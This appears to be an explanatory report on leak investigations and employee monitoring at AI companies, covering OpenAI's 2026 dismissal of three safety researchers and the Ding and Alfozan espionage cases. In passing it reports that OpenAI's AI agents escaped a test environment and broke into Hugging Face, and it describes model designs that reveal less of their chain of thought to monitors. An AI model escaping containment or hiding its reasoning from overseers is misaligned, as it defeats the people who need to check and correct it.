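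This account relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. The Decoder suggests that an internal AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented may be a clue to the system's design. Employees can ask that agent for complex analyses in ordinary language, and it draws on Slack messages, Google Docs and other stored knowledge. If the leak-tracing tool works similarly, any company whose staff use an AI assistant to search their shared files already has most of what it would need to build one.

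Such a tool would have plenty of messages to search at OpenAI. Former employees cited in Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* say everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss their work. A keyword search would miss a fact that the reporter had reworded, but a language model could flag that a story about a model "hiding its thinking" and an engineer's note about "fewer written steps" might describe the same thing.

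The tool would speed up the kind of record-matching that led investigators to Stephen Kim after the Fox News story on North Korea. But it starts from a published text, so it cannot trace a leak that is never published.

### Narrowing 3,000 people to 12

Suppose a news story reveals the name of an unreleased model and the date its training ended. The system finds the name in a planning document that 400 people could open, and the date in an engineering report open to 90. Within minutes, the investigators have narrowed their search from 3,000 employees to the 12 who could open both.

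The search would produce a short list even if the leaker was not on it. If the two groups of readers were statistically independent, about 12 people would belong to both by chance, because 400 × 90 / 3,000 = 12.

The leaker is certain to be on the list only if one person supplied both facts and learned them from those two documents. Reporters often combine information from several people. If one source gave the name and another gave the date, both sources might be missing from the list.

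If the investigators put the chance that one person took both facts from the documents at 60 percent, each of the 12 people would have, on average, a 5 percent chance of being the source. That is 150 times the chance for an employee picked at random, but each of the 12 is still very probably innocent.

Access logs could shorten the list, because many people never open documents they are allowed to read. If four of the 12 had opened both documents before the story appeared, the average chance for those four would rise to 15 percent. But they might be the four people who work on the model, who would have opened both documents anyway.

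The method fails when people pass on information by talking. Someone who heard the name and the date over lunch may have had no access to either document, so the search would clear the leaker and cast suspicion on 12 other people. It also fails when the information has spread widely. If a manager had announced the model's name in a company-wide Slack channel, the name would not rule anyone out. A laboratory where a few dozen staff could read almost everything would have the same problem, and compartmentalisation would make its leaks easier to trace.

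### Marked copies

An older method, sometimes called a canary trap, is to give each recipient a copy of the document with slightly different wording. If a newspaper quotes the document, the employer can check whose copy contains the quoted words.

A few small differences in wording are enough to give each person a different version of the document. Choosing between "large" and "substantial" in one sentence gives two versions. Four such choices give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, enough for the 12 people in the example, and 12 choices give 4,096, enough for a company of 3,000.

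A match is stronger evidence than a place on an access list, because it points to one copy of the document. But the newspaper has to publish enough of the original wording to identify that copy. If it quotes a sentence that contains only two of the four choices, about three of the 12 people will still match. A reporter who paraphrases everything removes the marks, and two recipients who compare their copies will notice that the wording differs.

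An employer could vary facts instead of words, for example by giving each person a different date for a product launch. A false date can survive a paraphrase, but some staff would plan around the wrong day. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked, and someone other than its recipient may have photographed it on the recipient's screen.

Language models could make marked copies much easier to produce by rewording a document for each reader as that person opens it. An employer could also combine the two methods, using the access search to find 12 names and then sending those people marked copies. That would work only if the source leaked again.

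### From a news story to three phones

OpenAI was looking for leakers well before anyone reported on the special ChatGPT. By mid-January 2024 it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" whose work would include analysing unusual activity, according to Futurism. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and reportedly dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Both had worked on safety. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two were supposed to have leaked.

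Aschenbrenner disputed the charge. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also warned that foreign intelligence services, such as China's, might be able to get into OpenAI's systems. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI said his dismissal had nothing to do with the warning.

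The 2026 case also centred on contact with an outside researcher. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on ways to monitor AI models by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out while working on a problem. In 2026 they worried that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had campaigned for slower AI development.

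The outside researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt because of a security incident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

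On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". If he was right, a search for documents that matched the story could have turned up the wrong ones. No public information connects the special version of ChatGPT with the investigation that followed.

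Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted after a chosen time.

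A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### What each side says

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed the violations and found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research. It later told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with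 an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

On 9 October, after the researchers published a letter defending themselves, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the company was very forgiving of honest mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that companies should keep advanced models open to monitoring. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

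OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being the source of the Astra story. They say they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

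Each of the three describes a different reason given for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but gave him no details. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He told the Journal that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels".
- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had kept his managers informed about those conversations.
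- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

Balesni and Korbak add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Both believe the company dismissed them because of their safety work. Balesni later said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

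Wang's case shows how an access log can mislead. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she asked nearly a year before her dismissal. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. A log would show that she had opened the message but not why. If her account is right, other company records would support it, including her request to IT and her message to the executive. An AI reviewer could find those records quickly if told to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given for her dismissal.

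Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken OpenAI's rules by using Signal to discuss company work, yet revealed nothing they considered secret. Much depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and the reports name only three people OpenAI dismissed. But the three were unusually prominent critics, and nobody outside the company can check its findings because it refuses to give details. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. It may also be unable to describe a mishandled secret without revealing it. An outside arbitrator sworn to secrecy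 could still examine the evidence.

In the statements quoted in these reports, OpenAI does not accuse the three of giving the Astra story to The Information. A leak investigation can uncover other violations, and an employer may act on those without finding the original source. The person who spoke to The Information could therefore still work at OpenAI.

### What a disappearing message can prove

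OpenAI could search Korbak's Slack messages with Greenblatt because they were on its own system. It could not search their Signal messages, because Signal encrypts messages so that only the devices in the chat can decrypt them. Investigators had to ask for a phone to see the rest of the conversation. A better AI reviewer would not have helped, since the company had no copy of those messages.

A phone also contains messages to family, friends and doctors. Whatever the law allows an employer to demand, an innocent person may refuse to unlock their phone to protect their privacy, and look guilty as a result. Unlocking it may not help them much either, because once messages have disappeared, the phone shows little more than that two people were in contact and chose to delete what they wrote.

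How much that fact counts as evidence depends on how many innocent people use the same setting. Suppose that 90 percent of leakers use disappearing messages, and that the setting is on the phone of one of the 12 people in the earlier example, who had a 5 percent chance of being the source. If 60 percent of innocent staff who talk to outside researchers also use it, the chance rises only to about 7 percent. If just 5 percent of them do, it rises to about 49 percent.

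Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". If that is true of OpenAI's safety researchers, using the setting is very weak evidence of who is leaking. People who worry about hackers and spies have good reason to delete sensitive messages, and a company trying to protect its secrets might normally want them to.

OpenAI still had a reasonable objection to the chats. If staff discuss company business in messages that delete themselves, the employer cannot check what they shared, and the staff lose the record that could clear them. If Korbak had kept all his messages to Greenblatt on Slack, he could have asked OpenAI to point to the one that broke the rules.

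A clear ban on Signal for company business, together with an approved way to reach outside evaluators, would let staff know what to avoid. It would also help investigators, because fewer innocent people would use the app for work, so finding a work chat there would be stronger evidence of a leak. But an employer that announced the ban only after an investigation had begun would get neither benefit, since innocent staff would already have such chats on their phones.

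These searches would do little against a careful leaker. After the publicity about the three phones, anyone at OpenAI who meant to pass on secrets would know to buy a second phone or meet in person. Someone with nothing to hide is more likely to keep using one phone for everything.

### Fear of talking to outsiders

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The letter makes a similar claim and attributes the fear to the abrupt dismissals and the rumours about them. According to The Hans India, Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

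These accounts are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company. OpenAI's research leaders say the company has spirited and highly critical debates about safety every day. Korbak himself had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes that post and notes that people still at the company had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid to comment, but employees of any large company might stay quiet about a public dispute over colleagues.

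The fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Staff know that three people lost their jobs after talking to an outside researcher, but not which conversation or document OpenAI objected to. The safest response is to avoid all such contact, including contact that OpenAI wants. OpenAI cannot prevent this chilling effect if it keeps its reasons secret, because staff cannot adjust their behaviour to reasons they do not know.

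On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November.

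"Whistleblower" is an awkward word for the three, who say they disclosed nothing confidential. California law may not have protected them anyway. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said it protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who give information to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as reserving judgement on whether OpenAI acted rightly.

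On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals as a pretext to shut such groups out, but it did not. The access still falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo may speak to, and that Transluce may speak only to researchers the company has approved.

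These limits protect secrets, but they also make it easier to work out who said what. If an assessor has spoken to only five people and then publishes a criticism that isn't in any document, the company can list the suspects without a special version of ChatGPT. Staff who want to report a problem would know this before they agreed to talk.

Anthropic, by contrast, tells employees to share information with METR's evaluators except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak. An employee may still misjudge a borderline case, but does not have to guess whether talking to the evaluators is itself an offence.

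## Two spying cases inside AI companies

A company can take a long time to notice that an employee is copying or recording secrets for private use, because the secrets don't appear in the news. Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files from Google for almost a year without anyone there stopping him. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan secretly recorded dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI.

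Officials have described both cases as threats to national security, but neither man now has a conviction for spying. A judge overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage but let his convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. Alfozan faces one charge, of intercepting speech. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against him are unproven.

### Ding: 18 months from the first upload to the first alert

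Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The upload dates below come from NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the dates of Google's response come mainly from the indictment.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account | First recorded signal |
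| June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up | |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends | |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, and Google detects it within days | First alert |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him | First action |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he runs a company in China and cuts off his access | |
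| 6 March 2024 | The FBI arrests him | |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts | |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge throws out the seven espionage convictions | |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to a day less than 12 months in prison | |

According to the indictment, Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, and the company also kept badge records and camera footage. But Ding avoided notice at first by changing the form of the material before uploading it, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Google found the logs of those uploads when it searched his past network activity after 29 December.

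The slow pace of the copying may also have helped Ding avoid detection. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and a later one more than 1,000. Spread over the first series of uploads, those totals average about one to three files a day, which would not look like a sudden bulk theft. Comparing Ding's activity with his own past behavior might still have revealed the copying, because he had been at Google for about three years before the uploads began.

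Ding appears to have continued taking Google's material after the company first questioned him. He told the investigator that he had uploaded the December files as evidence of his work and that he had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, but did not mention his earlier uploads. Trial evidence summarised in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* indicates that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after the interview.

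An AI reviewer could have searched 18 months of Ding's activity on the day of the first alert, and the investigator would have known about the earlier uploads before hearing his explanation. Google might then have cut off his access three weeks sooner and called the FBI before he could download the files. But most of the files had already been outside Google's control for at least seven months.

There were other warning signs outside the upload logs. Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan in 2023 and promoted it to investors without telling Google. While he was in China, he had an intern scan his Google badge to make it appear that he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Software that compared the badge records with the location of his network logins, or with the camera footage, could have exposed this almost immediately.

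The court case showed how hard it can be to establish whom a theft was meant to help. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced the first charges, four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later raised these to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, or knew he would, during the months of copying. He may have been trying mainly to build a business.

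Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen, and went above the standard sentencing range of zero to six months. He also imposed two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

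### Alfozan: six weeks from the first question to the first recorder

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The allegations below come from the criminal complaint and later court filings, as the press and the FBI have described them. *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, gives the dates of the earliest questions.

| Date in 2026 | Alleged or reported event | Stage |
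|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and who meets in them | First recorded signal |
| September | He records dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI | |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone using his wife's chatbot account asks how to build and hide a recorder | |
| 28 September | He installs a recorder in an executive conference room | |
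| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it in a security sweep | First alert |
| By 5 October | OpenAI puts a camera in the room | First action |
| 5 October | The camera films him looking behind the television where the recorder had been | |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him | |
| 27 October | A grand jury indicts him | |
| 24 November | A judge orders his release on a $1 million bond | |

The recorder was small, inexpensive and encrypted. OpenAI recovered no files from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. On 5 October, staff found a similar recorder in an unattended bag that held Alfozan's wallet and identification.

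Press accounts of the evidence differ. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, puts Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, while Kikar HaShabbat reports eight. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing him planting the device. According to the complaint, however, the room had no camera when he installed it. The footage shows him returning after OpenAI had found the device.

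The two days between installation and discovery also make OpenAI's security look better than it was. In November, prosecutors said they had found recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his computer, some with AI-generated transcripts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. If so, he had been recording for weeks before the sweep, though it is unclear how.

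It is also unclear why he wanted them. Prosecutors say he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They have suggested that he may have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both. His lawyers deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia or had any covert ties to its government.

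Prosecutors have given a mixed account. A week before the bail hearing on 24 November, they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the hearing, one prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him anyway, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

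On 25 November, prosecutors asked another judge to put Alfozan back in custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. His lawyer says he has complied with the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court was due to hear the request on 3 December. The trial is set to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Alfozan could receive up to five years in prison if convicted.

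### What OpenAI's models contributed

OpenAI said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified the employee who planted it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* notes that OpenAI has not claimed its models identified him independently. People found the recorder, and the camera footage and the bag gave investigators strong evidence without help from a language model. Several news reports nevertheless took OpenAI's statement to mean that AI had caught him.

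The most specific link seems to have come from the chatbot. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, questions from the wife's account included an identifier unique to the recorder that OpenAI found. Her account also had several technical details in common with Alfozan's own. Software can easily match a code on a device with the same code in a log, but only once someone has the device.

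Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI might have been able to search records that an ordinary employer could never see. Google was in a similar position with Ding, because he uploaded its files to an account on Google's cloud service. An AI monopolist might run many of the services that its staff and their families use at home. Searching their accounts could reveal a leak, but it would also extend workplace surveillance to relatives who don't work for the company. Other customers might also stop trusting the service.

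### Could the records have stopped either man?

Most of the delay in both cases came before the first alert. Google took about 18 months to notice Ding's uploads but questioned him within a week of his December upload. At OpenAI, six weeks passed between the first reported question about rooms and the discovery of the recorder, and the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days later. An earlier alert would therefore have saved much more time than a faster investigation after it.

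AI could have read Alfozan's questions to OpenAI's internal tool as he typed them. One reportedly asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, and another asked for the day's meetings in a particular room. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, he also asked about meetings with a Saudi ministry and the Saudi state AI company. Prosecutors say he had no authority to use the executive room, so an AI reviewer that knew his duties might have flagged the combination as unusual.

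But these questions look much more suspicious after someone has found a recorder. Staff routinely ask where meetings are, and a Saudi engineer might reasonably be curious about his employer's dealings with his own country. If one percent of OpenAI's 3,000 staff asked something equally odd in a given month, the company would have 30 people to consider, and probably none of them would be planting recorders.

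The security team could still act on such a weak signal by protecting rooms instead of accusing anyone. If the 30 people had asked about ten rooms, the team could search all ten that week and put a camera outside the most sensitive ones. Innocent people wouldn't have to explain themselves or hand over a phone. A search in early September might have found a recorder if one was already in place, and a lock that opened only for executives and their assistants might have kept Alfozan out of the room.

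The questions on his wife's chatbot account would have been harder to act on. Some were about continuous recording and live listening, which would also interest someone building a baby monitor, and Alfozan had a three-month-old son. The questions about hiding the device were more suspicious, but they were on a relative's account with an outside service, as far as is publicly known, and they began only four days before the alleged installation.

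Checks on his life outside work would probably have revealed little of use. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he had no criminal record and earned $385,000 a year, plus a $2.2 million share grant. He had applied for US citizenship, and his interview was due in November. The Los Angeles Times found that he was listed as a partner at a Saudi investment firm and had spoken on a podcast about eventually going home. Many foreign engineers have similar ties and plans. The messages with the Saudi royal were much more informative, but they were on his private WhatsApp account.

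Ding's case was better suited to automatic prevention, because the files left through Google's network. Software could have held each transfer to a personal account until somebody approved it. An AI system could make that approval quick, and a mistake would briefly delay an innocent engineer. Ding's method might have defeated a filter that looked only for company files, but it would have worked less well against a system that compared the meaning of the outgoing text with Google's documents. Nobody has tested such a system on his uploads, so this is a guess.

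No comparable filter exists for speech. Once a recorder has transmitted or stored a conversation, the employer can try to find the device but may not know who has already heard the recording. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, but that is little evidence of what executives might have discussed in the room.

### Too many people with access

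Both men worked in companies where many people could see valuable information. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that much of what he took was available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this defence. But if the lawyers were right about access, Google was relying on monitoring to protect documents that were open to many people who had no need to read them.

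A Reuters report of November 2026, carried by NDTV, describes a similar problem at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company said it kept most of its code in one shared collection. Anyone who could open the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and came away thinking that managers cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

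OpenAI disputes part of this picture. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls. The shared collection, it said, does not contain model weights or all of its code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research and now regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. Its spokeswoman said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The five sources are unnamed, and some of their complaints concern earlier practices, so the report is weaker evidence about OpenAI's security today.

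The size and complexity of the shared code may once have protected it, because a thief would have struggled to find the useful parts. AI agents can now search it quickly and cheaply, which helps thieves as well as the people trying to catch them. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI staff's ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared code.

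OpenAI's internal AI tool creates a related risk. Prosecutors say Alfozan used it to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. A tool that searches everything can combine scattered information into a useful answer for someone who should not have it. The tool also records the question, but investigators can use that record only after the person has the answer. The company could limit each person's answers to information from documents they need for their work.

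Limiting access can prevent more leaks than a good detector. Suppose each of 3,000 employees is equally likely to leak a project's secrets. Limiting the project to the 60 who work on it would cut the expected number of leaks by 98 percent. A detector that stopped 90 percent of leaks would leave five times as many and would have to watch all 3,000 people. Access limits would also make detection easier, since an attempt by anyone outside the project to open its files would be a clear reason for an alert.

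Those limits would slow some work down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI seems to have accepted some slowdown, since one of Reuters' sources said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept a fairly open research culture to attract staff and help people build on each other's ideas. Restricting access would put some of that at risk, but the company would not have to read anyone's messages.

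## What monitoring costs in morale, output and recruitment

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in call centres, offices and experiments where the employer wanted to know how hard people were working. On average, monitoring makes people slightly more stressed and less satisfied, and has almost no effect on their output. An ordinary employer might accept these effects, but an AI monopolist would also have to worry that monitoring could make one loyal employee resentful enough to leak.

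### Stress, satisfaction and output

The best summaries of the evidence are two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combines 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people. An earlier version of the second study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), combines 73 samples and gives separate results for different purposes of monitoring.

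The table shows correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The 2020 figures include a correction for measurement error that tends to make correlations slightly larger.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
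| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | not reported |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | not reported | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

Most of these effects are small. If stress follows a bell curve and half the workers are monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59 percent of unmonitored workers, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The equivalent figure for rule-breaking is about 57 percent.

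Monitoring may affect stress more in real jobs than in laboratory experiments. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in field studies and none in laboratory studies, one of which had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But most of the field studies only compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones. Employers may monitor more heavily in jobs that are already stressful, or after staff have broken rules, so some of the correlation may have other causes.

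Monitoring for leaks may also be less stressful than the kind most of these studies examined. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and about zero when it did not. Monitoring was also associated with lower satisfaction when workers had performance targets. Software that looks for leaks doesn't have to score anyone's work or set targets. But it may read private conversations, which Ravid and colleagues place among the most invasive kinds of monitoring.

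We can infer little about AI researchers from this evidence. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and many of the field studies took place in call centres, where work is highly standardised. An average effect of zero on such work does not rule out a loss in work that depends on trying odd ideas and admitting mistakes.

König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that the small averages may come from effects that cancel each other out. Even a true average of zero could therefore hide large effects on individuals. Monitoring might make one person more careful and another more rebellious. The two would balance for an employer that cares about average output, but in a laboratory trying to prevent every leak, one person's extra caution would not make up for another's new resentment.

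Monitoring can also improve the behaviour it measures while making something else worse. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2020 study in which electronic monitoring made truck drivers less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash. Laboratory staff who knew their employer read their chat messages might move sensitive conversations to cafés, where strangers could overhear them.

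### Working behind a curtain

A field experiment in a Chinese factory in 2009 gives the clearest evidence that observation can reduce output. The factory made mobile data cards on open production lines, where managers could see everyone. Students working undercover found that operators had quicker ways to do their jobs, which they hid when managers came near. The operators had no financial reason to work faster, but they wanted to keep production moving and avoid complaints. They kept their improvements secret because explaining them to managers took time and required data the operators did not have.

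The researcher had planned to make the lines more visible, but an operator said the workers would be much more productive with curtains all around, so the researcher tested that instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, worked behind curtains for five months.

The two lines averaged 216 good units an hour before the change and 240 behind the curtains, while output on the other lines barely changed. The gain was about 7 to 12 percent, depending on how the analysis adjusts for differences between lines and days. The workers probably didn't produce more just because they knew they were in an experiment, since output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were there for the day shift.

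The experiment involved only two lines, and factory work is very different from research. But AI researchers also try things that a manager might question, and may not want to defend each one before they know whether it works. If software reads every message and notebook, they may stick to methods that are easy to explain. An AI monopolist might lose little output this way, because AI systems do most of its research, but it would still need its human staff to question results and notice mistakes.

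The factory kept measuring hourly output and defects throughout the experiment, so managers still knew how well each line was doing. A laboratory could also judge its researchers by their results, but those results would not reveal a leak, because stealing an idea does not reduce the laboratory's output. To catch a leak as it happens, the laboratory has to watch what people do.

### How monitoring could cause a leak

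*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies suggesting that monitoring can encourage misconduct. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report stealing equipment, ignoring instructions or deliberately working slowly. In an experiment with 200 employees, the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others when given the chance.

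Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. People who know they are being watched may come to feel that preventing misconduct is the watcher's responsibility rather than their own. In a laboratory, an employee might decide that anything the software allows is acceptable, and talk more freely in places it does not cover.

Resentment could have a similar effect. Siegel and colleagues describe the idea that staff see monitoring as a sign of distrust, feel that their employer has broken an understanding with them, and mistreat the employer in return. This is the more worrying possibility for leaks, because it might give staff a reason to harm the laboratory when they had none before. Disgruntlement and revenge are common motives among people who volunteer secrets to a foreign government.

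The evidence for either mechanism is modest. The correlation of 0.09 for rule-breaking rests on 11 samples totalling 2,815 people, including earlier work by Thiel's group. The studies covered behaviour such as using the internet for private purposes at work, usually reported by the workers themselves. Some of the research that Siegel and colleagues cite found that monitoring reduced misconduct. Nobody has shown in a controlled study that monitoring causes people to leak secrets.

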